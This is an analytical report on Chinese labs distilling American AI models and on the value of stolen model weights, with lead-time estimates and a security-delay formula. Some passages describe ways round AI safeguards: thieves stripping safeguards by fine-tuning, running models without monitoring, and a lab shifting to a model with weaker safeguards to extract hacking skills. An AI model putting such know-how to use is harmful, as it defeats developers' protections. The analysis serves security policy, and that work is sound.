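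### Whether DeepSeek needed American models for R1

US agencies allege that DeepSeek used output from Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to help train its systems, including R1, according to ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation*. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that DeepSeek used a "distillation attack" to create R1.

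By DeepSeek's own account, copying another model's answers could have played little part in the most important step. R1-Zero learned without worked solutions, using a method that other groups have since repeated, and V3-Base's training text is older than o1.

Copying is more plausible in the later stages of training, because outsiders can't check which models wrote the examples that DeepSeek used for fine-tuning. Epoch AI estimates that the whole set was 6.4 billion tokens, so even a small copying campaign could have supplied a useful share. DeepSeek most likely worked out reasoning training for itself, with OpenAI's announcement as a large hint, and may have used other models' answers to refine the result.

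The evidence of dependence is stronger for the agents of 2026. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train three generations of Qwen models, from 3.5 to 3.7. The claim that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable for Kimi K3 is doubtful, since Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect.

### How much text the rivals collected

If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed, Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February. Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it on about 20 billion tokens. Lambert considers ten times as much very reasonable, so the amount Moonshot and MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

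Lambert thinks DeepSeek's share was too small to matter much. At the same number of tokens per exchange, its 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the fine-tuning set for R1. CNAS overstates how useful the campaigns were to DeepSeek because it divides the total among all three companies before comparing it with R1's set. DeepSeek collected about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July, but it had already released V4 by then.

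At the lengths Lambert assumed, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, between a tenth and a quarter of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. This estimate is very uncertain. The US agencies describe billions of tokens from millions of requests, so the average exchange may have been much shorter.

The price of buying a model's answers would not deter a large company. Dwarkesh calculates that a trillion tokens from Claude Opus 4.6 would cost $25 million at the list price, about 40% of the estimated cost of renting the hardware to train Llama 3.1 405B.

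The amount of text is also a crude measure of its value. Lambert notes that training on a particular teacher's answers sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. He adds that the best teacher is often smaller than one would expect. Alibaba had over six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot between May and July, yet Moonshot built the open-weight model that came closest to the frontier that autumn. The two companies differ in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence that volume doesn't decide the outcome.

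### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that a rival can reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute by learning from a better model. It bases this guess on three comparisons.

Qwen models distilled from R1 matched the science scores of ordinary models that had used several times as much pretraining compute. In maths, they matched ordinary models that had used a hundred or more times as much. Such a large difference between two subjects suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to how much pretraining compute distillation saves overall.

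Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold reduction as an upper limit on the effect of distillation, because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements.

The third comparison is with OpenAI's "mini" models, which it distils from its larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer weights, but human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other tests. OpenAI has full access to its own models, so a rival with only the models' answers might save less.

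These comparisons measure different things (pretraining compute, training tokens and model size), and Epoch AI calls the evidence "shoddy". If the saving is threefold, though, a developer without it would have to wait seven to ten months for the same gain from algorithmic efficiency, which is rising four- to sixfold a year. Open models usually trail by four to seven months on general tests, so losing access to better models' answers could more than double their lag unless their developers found a substitute.

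Lambert is more sceptical. He wrote in February that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese models' post-training and that its effect would be hard to measure as a difference in months.

### Why no outsider can run the decisive experiment

The most direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train a Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outsiders can't do this because they lack the developer's starting model, its private training data and the distilled data, which is scattered among the American companies that run the models. Some starting models, including V3-Base, are public, but the data is not. Full-size runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers might be using distillation differently by the time the results came in. For example, grading a task that takes 10 million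 tokens to solve may have different effects from grading one that takes 10,000.

Chinese models are closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI. This could be because science and programming skills are easier to copy, or because companies with few chips concentrate on skills that customers will pay for. CNAS concludes that nobody can tell the two explanations apart without inside information.

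Anthropic can test part of the question because it has the teacher model. It reports that distillation gave its own test models significant gains in programming, reasoning and agent work, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. The amount of data those companies collected can therefore help a great deal, but the result doesn't show how much it added for companies that already had good data and large reinforcement learning runs of their own.

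### Whether distillation explains the steady lag

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation would explain why the lag has been so steady. Each new release gives the followers a better model to copy, so they improve when the leaders do. MiniMax's behavior fits this explanation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

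CNAS offers some indirect evidence that Chinese developers depend on distillation. A researcher at Fudan University said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on "shortcuts". China also has a less developed industry for expert-written data and reinforcement learning tasks, which suggests that its developers get such material elsewhere. CNAS adds that skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would be unlikely to pay for distillation campaigns that didn't work. This is persuasive evidence that distillation is worth paying for, but it costs little, so the benefit need not be large.

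The main counterargument is that a developer can't outsource reinforcement learning. Lambert notes that generating the model's own attempts takes most of the compute, and that another model's attempts can't replace them. Distillation is most useful for the first round of fine-tuning, especially when a model enters a field where it is weak, and Lambert's example is a physics benchmark on which American companies are far ahead. After that round, a developer still has to generate and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning to get near GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

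A rival could still use the better model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert doubts this helps much, because such grading is messy and the strongest models are too expensive to use for it. Anthropic's account of Zhipu partly supports him. Zhipu used Claude to write tasks and judge answers, but most of its 3 million exchanges over ten days in June went into cleaning reasoning it had already collected, which is preparation for fine-tuning.

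Even if Lambert is right that distillation can explain only part of the followers' progress, they might not have kept up without it. Distillation gives developers a better starting model, which makes later reinforcement learning cheaper, and most of the leading Chinese developers appear to have had that help in 2026. The measured lags therefore apply to rivals who could learn from the leaders' products.

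Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. This may provide a better test of whether distillation is the main cause of the short lag. If it is, rival models trained after the autumn of 2026 should fall further behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro reached customers less than two weeks after the announcement, so it is probably too early to be a fair test. Rivals can also turn to other companies' models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that even a complete stop to distillation would be only a temporary setback, and that it would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies with plenty of their own data.

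### What this means for the value of stolen weights

Distillation supports the argument that delaying weight theft achieves little when anyone can query the model, because a rival without the weights can still train its own model on the answers.

The value of stolen weights depends on how well the developer prevents distillation, which is training another model on its model's answers. Suppose a rival needs six months to match a new model with distillation and twelve months without it. Stealing the weights on release day would save the rival six months if distillation is possible and twelve if the developer has blocked it. A developer that blocks distillation therefore has more reason to protect its weights, because they become more attractive to thieves.

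Rivals also can't distill a model that is withheld from them, so they would have to steal its weights to get it. Anthropic reported in September that seven Chinese developers had targeted its public models since February, but that it had seen no attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Claude Mythos 5, which the general public can't use.

A developer can also withhold a single skill. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking ability before releasing GLM-5.3 but gave up because Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful. This protection is imperfect. In Anthropic's experiments, a student model could gain dangerous skills from a teacher model's general reasoning even when the training examples contained little about those subjects.

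Zhipu then turned to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. GLM-5.3 gained some of the abilities that had led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. By this account, Zhipu narrowed Anthropic's lead by using other American models, without access to Mythos Preview. Withholding a model therefore gives less protection once a competitor sells one with similar skills.

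## What stolen weights would add

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer, who can't then cut off access, hide the chain of thought or refuse a request. The benefit to a company that could build an equally good model within months is harder to estimate, because the evidence is mostly expert opinion.

By 2024, RAND knew of only one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Both models, one from Meta and one from the French company Mistral, ended up on the internet, so neither case shows what a single rival would gain from a secret copy.

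RAND based its analysis on interviews with 32 experts. Most were security specialists, who know how a thief might get in but not necessarily what a rival would do with the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and said they did not try to quantify the impact of a theft. Testimony to Congress offers informed judgement but little new data, and some witnesses work for companies with a stake in the outcome. A scenario can show how a theft might unfold, but its numbers are assumptions.

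### What the file contains and what it leaves out

A frontier model's parts fall roughly into three groups, according to how a rival could get them without the weights.

| Part | Without stealing the weights | Do stolen weights provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training for maths and programming | Months, given a strong base model | The skill, but not the method or the problems |
| A base model somewhat behind the frontier | At once, by downloading one | Yes, but this adds little |
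| Published methods and public training data | Weeks or months | No |
| A frontier base model with broad knowledge | Slowly, through a large pretraining run | Yes, though usually after post-training |
| Skill at long work that is hard to check | Slowly, one kind of task at a time | The skill, but not the practice environments or graders |
| Experienced engineers and a training platform | Slowly | No |
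| Large numbers of advanced chips | Slowly, and export controls limit China's supply | No |
| A withheld model's abilities before anyone matches them | Only by theft | Yes |
| A closed model's full reasoning and token probabilities | Only by theft | Yes, once the thief runs the model |
| The developer's private data, code and records of experiments | Only by a separate theft, or partly by hiring its staff | No |

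The last row refers to the developer's originals. A rival can build its own substitutes for all of them without taking anything.

To use the weights, a thief also needs the architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND thinks the thief might be able to infer it from the file. One participant in an online forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, explains that such a file lists every block of weights with its size and usually a descriptive name. If a detail is missing, such as the simple function that each unit applies to its input, the thief can try the common choices and see which gives the best test results.

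An unusual design would be much harder to work out. Another participant guesses that it could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much of the design is new. Getting Google's Gemma model to work properly took considerable effort even though Google had published a description and some faulty code. These are guesses by forum users, but both the discussion and RAND suggest that a thief would rarely have to work out the design from the weights alone. Many employees need to know the architecture, and a thief who can reach the weights can probably take part of the code too.

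The data, code and records that don't come with stolen weights matter most when the thief wants to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's preferences. Someone who had stolen the idea before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have improved every model they trained afterwards. Stolen weights lose their value as soon as better models appear, which now takes months.

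Banerjee mentions one exception, which is that a thief could ask the model about the company's methods if the developer had trained it on internal documents. A reader replied that current models don't reveal how their developers trained them, and doubted that this information is in their training data.

The thefts Toner described to the Senate in April 2026 all involved things that weights don't provide. In January, a jury found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of information from Google, much of it about the company's AI chips. In early April, hackers took four terabytes of data, about the size of a leading model's weights, from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner thinks much of that data could help train advanced models. A rival with both this kind of data and stolen weights would have much more than either theft could provide alone.

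### Building on a stolen model

Toner points out that a thief can modify a stolen model and build on it. The thief would get the result of pretraining, which is slow to rebuild, from the stolen weights. It would then add its own post-training, which is quick, for whatever it wanted the model to do.

Cursor legally built its Composer models on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, which shows how well post-training another developer's model can work. DeepSeek needed only about 5% as many GPU-hours to turn V3 into R1 as it had used to train V3. A thief shouldn't expect to match a frontier developer's post-training with so little compute today, but the stolen model would already have most of the skills.

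A thief who gets only the finished model, without the separate base model file, could still improve it without serious difficulty, but would have to work with the training it has already received. Moonshot turned Kimi K3 into the better Kimi K3.1 Pro with more post-training, and many groups improved R1's distilled versions in the same way. RAND expects that a thief could use a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring, and Banerjee thinks the thief could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

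A rival with the stolen weights could also use the model to train its own models. It could record, in any quantity, the token probabilities and full reasoning that companies usually hide from customers, and use them to transfer the stolen model's abilities to a smaller model that suits its chips. It could also use the stolen model to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning. This would speed up development of the rival's next model even after the stolen one was outdated.

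### Why the weights might be worth little

Banerjee doubts that stolen weights would fetch much money. The thief could offer the model to the public, but a state such as Russia has too few chips to compete with OpenAI on price. If the stolen model was better than anything on sale, its developer could respond by releasing its own best model. Other governments might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but Banerjee is unsure that they would, since open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind. Selling the model openly would also be risky, because the developer could have trained it to react to a secret phrase that would identify the copy.

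Banerjee dictated this list in seven minutes and spent an hour polishing it, so it is a set of reasonable conjectures rather than a study. The list's argument about profit doesn't apply to a government that wants the model for its own use.

Muffett relies on the history of Unix, an operating system that AT&T controlled. Universities got the source code under strict legal terms, but people widely ignored them and programmers passed copies around. Around 1995, the open-source system Linux became a credible replacement, and the secrets in the Unix code stopped mattering. Muffett expects open models to make the secrets of closed models irrelevant in the same way, and thinks developers should compete by innovating faster.

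The comparison is weaker than it looks. By Muffett's dates, Unix's owners had about twenty years before Linux caught up, which doesn't suggest that secrecy is worthless. Source code also differs from weights because programmers can read it, learn from it and write the next version. The new owner of a stolen model learns much less from it. This difference supports Muffett's conclusion but not the analogy.

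Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs* called for extreme security in 2024, but conceded that the weights of the time were not very valuable. It argued that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe "doesn't do that much" for China's government. It described research secrets as the more urgent problem, and estimated that stealing them would be worth as much to China as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger.

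These arguments are most convincing for a model that is already on sale and has close competitors, because rivals will soon match it anyway.

### Why they might be worth a great deal

A thief avoids the cost of creating the model, which Toner puts at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This saving probably matters little to a large state. Brundage cites reports that the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme cost around a billion dollars. A government willing to spend that much could pay for a training run, if it had the chips and engineers. It would steal the model to save time, or to get a model it couldn't build itself.

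Brundage wants stealing a model to cost much more than rebuilding it. By that standard, a cheap model needs less security than one that costs billions to build. Brundage also expects some weights to deserve protection regardless of how capable the model is, because the developer trained them on very sensitive data or uses them for very sensitive tasks. A rival with an equally capable model would still want those weights.

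Stolen weights would be most valuable if the model could speed up AI research. Banerjee, otherwise sceptical, sees "decent value" in stealing an unreleased model that does this. In Banerjee's example, OpenAI has a private model that makes research five times as fast. If a rival's own models gave it no speed-up, three months with the stolen model would let it do 15 months of research, 12 more than it could have done alone. With a model that made research only 1.5 times as fast, the rival would gain a month and a half.

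A stolen model can benefit a rival even after the point when the rival would have matched it. The rival can use the stolen model to improve its next one, and it keeps that improvement after the stolen model becomes outdated. The size of this effect is uncertain because research also needs chips for experiments.

*Lock Down the Labs* takes this argument furthest. It warns that if China stole a model able to do AI research by itself, China could automate its own research at once, and any American lead would vanish. It also argues that a lead of one or two years would leave time to make very powerful AI safe, but a lead of one or two months would not.

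Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, applies a similar argument to the present in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if other countries can take much of it overnight through distillation, stolen weights or copied secrets, and therefore counts extra time to improve security among the benefits of slowing down AI research.

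### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed account of a theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It describes a race between OpenBrain, the leading American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, which is about six months behind in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders wonder whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one.

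In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies wait to steal a model until OpenBrain, a fictional US company, has Agent-2. By January 2027, OpenBrain has the model, which triples the speed of its research on algorithms, and keeps it private. In February, the spies use an insider's login to copy about 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers, which takes less than two hours. By August, DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company, has added its own post-training to Agent-2 and is two months behind OpenBrain.

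The starting point was a good forecast. A reader pointed out in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, six months after an American model first exceeded that score. Other ways of counting give a shorter lag.

Nothing comparable can confirm the effect of the theft, and the fall from six months to two has other causes in the story. China merges its best researchers into a single project and gives them a growing share of its chips. A spy tells DeepCent about the design of Agent-3, OpenBrain's next model, and about OpenBrain's plans for Agent-4.

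Each month of lead is also worth more research at the later date. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's research on algorithms 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead is worth about nine months of unaided research. Between June and August 2027, the speed-up rises from 10 to 25 times, so a two-month lead is worth 20 to 50 months. DeepCent is therefore further behind in research, even though it trails OpenBrain by fewer months. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress in the scenario, so the overall gap grows less than the gap in algorithms.

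Comparing DeepCent with OpenBrain's American competitors isolates the effect of the theft a little better. Those competitors don't steal Agent-2, and in July they release models approaching what OpenBrain had in January. DeepCent had Agent-2 itself in February. If it would otherwise have kept pace with the American competitors, the theft saved it about five months.

We still can't judge from the scenario how likely any of this is. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement that explains the theft, relies partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops. The scenario team has since stressed that 2027 was its single most likely year for very powerful AI, while its median estimates were somewhat later. If AI speeds up research less than the team assumed, a stolen model is worth less.

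However, it is plausible that thieves would wait. A government that expects only one successful theft should save it for a model that matters, so the absence of a known theft would be only weak evidence that weights are worthless or that they are safe.

### The chips needed to use it

DeepCent never catches up with OpenBrain, mainly because it has half as much computing power. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario, defends this outcome. It estimates that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%. Even if China combined most of its chips in one project and American companies stayed separate, the leading American company would have 15–20% of the world total and the Chinese project 10%.

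Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this more important than a lead of a few months. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many copies. The advantage in research would be smaller, because a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast.

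By this account, stealing the weights would remove the difference in model quality but leave the difference in numbers. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chip-making tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic favours export controls, so the testimony is not neutral, but the estimates above lend it some support.

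The objection is much weaker for a thief who needs only a few copies. A three-terabyte model would fit on about 38 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Processing text takes some more memory, but many companies and almost any government could obtain a cluster of this size. RAND cites an estimate from GPT-4's time that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or under $5,000 per billion.

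How many chips a thief needs depends on what they want to do with the model. Serving millions of customers or replacing office workers across an economy takes an enormous number, while finding weaknesses in a few hundred computer networks takes far fewer. AI research is in between, because the thief needs chips for experiments as well as for running the model.

### What a delay is worth

The effect of better security on a rival's progress can be estimated with a simple calculation. Suppose a thief takes a model's weights *t* months after the developer finishes it, and the rival would take *L* months to match it independently. The rival then has the capability after *t* or *L* months, whichever is smaller. If security measures move the theft from month t₁ to month t₂, the developer keeps its lead for longer by

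$$\min(t_2, L) - \min(t_1, L)$$

Suppose the measures delay a theft by eleven months, from month 1 to month 12. If the rival needs four months to match the model without the weights, it gets the capability in month 4 instead of month 1, and the developer gains three months. If the rival needs ten months, the developer gains nine.

| Months the rival needs (*L*) | Theft moves from month 1 to 3 | From month 1 to 6 | From month 1 to 12 | From month 6 to 12 |
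|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| 15 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 6 |

The last column starts with zeros because a rival that needs two or four months to rebuild the model has matched it before month 6. But a short delay soon after the developer finishes the model holds the rival back for almost the full length of the delay. Delaying a theft from month 1 to month 3 holds the rival back by two months, whether it needs four months or fifteen to rebuild the model.

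Private use before release makes the gain from delaying theft larger. If the developer uses the model internally for three months and the rival matches it four months after release, then *L*, counted from the day the developer finished the model, is seven months. Postponing the theft from month 1 to month 12 then gains six months, whereas counting *L* from the release date would give only three.

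The value of *L* is disputed. In June 2026, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If Chinese developers needed that long to match a new model, the same delay would gain five to eight months. The article also mentions a Stanford report suggesting that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage in quality. If so, the delay would gain almost nothing. Both estimates describe the present gap, so they are only a rough guide to how long Chinese developers would take to match the next model.

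#### The assumptions

The calculation assumes that a stolen model is useful immediately. In *AI 2027*, though, DeepCent has to work quickly to get Agent-2 running efficiently. If that work takes a month, a theft in month 1 gives the rival the capability in month 2, and the gains from the eleven-month delay fall from three and nine months to two and eight months.

It also treats *L* as fixed, although a developer can lengthen it by stopping distillation or leaks of its methods. Methods are hard to protect. Dean says an important secret can fit in one kilobyte of text and calls that about a million times smaller than two terabytes of weights, though by those figures it is two billion times smaller. About a thousand employees of a leading company have broad access to such secrets and could probably repeat them from memory. Brundage thinks protecting most of these secrets is too costly, but that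 a developer can protect the weights because hardly anyone needs direct access to the file.

*L* also varies between a single model's skills. A rival might match its maths in two months and its hacking skills in ten. For a criminal group that could never train a frontier model, *L* is the time until someone publishes an equally useful one. That could take longer than the usual lag of open-weight models, because developers sometimes remove dangerous skills before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

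Security measures usually change the probability of a theft rather than its date. If they cut the chance of a theft in month 1 from 80% to 20%, and there is no theft later, the expected gain is 60% of the gain from preventing a theft that was certain to happen. That is 1.8 months if the rival needs four months to match the model on its own, and 5.4 months if it needs ten.

The formula covers a single theft, but a thief who keeps access can take every new model. A rival that needs ten months to match each model, but steals each one after a month, will always be one month behind. Detecting the thief and ending its access could matter more than delaying the first theft.

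The calculation also doesn't subtract the progress a developer loses to security measures. Brundage warns that strict measures slow research and can drive researchers to competitors. If they slow a developer by 10% for a year, it loses about 1.2 months of progress. This is less than the three months gained in the example with *L* at four, but more than the one month gained with *L* at two. *Lock Down the Labs* argues that a country can benefit from trading speed for security even when the company doing so falls behind its domestic competitors.

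Finally, the calculation treats every month as equally valuable. A month's lead is worth little for writing marketing text, but for finding software weaknesses it may be enough time to repair the most important ones. If models greatly speed up research, a month with the best model will also be worth more later than it is now.

Security takes longer to build than most of these leads last. Dean counts a company as secure against a class of attackers if it has a 95% chance of defeating their attempts to steal its weights in under two months. Dean expects that moving from protection against criminal gangs to protection against the most capable states would take about a year, even as a top government priority. A developer that waits to start this work until it has a model worth stealing would therefore probably finish after a rival had matched that model.
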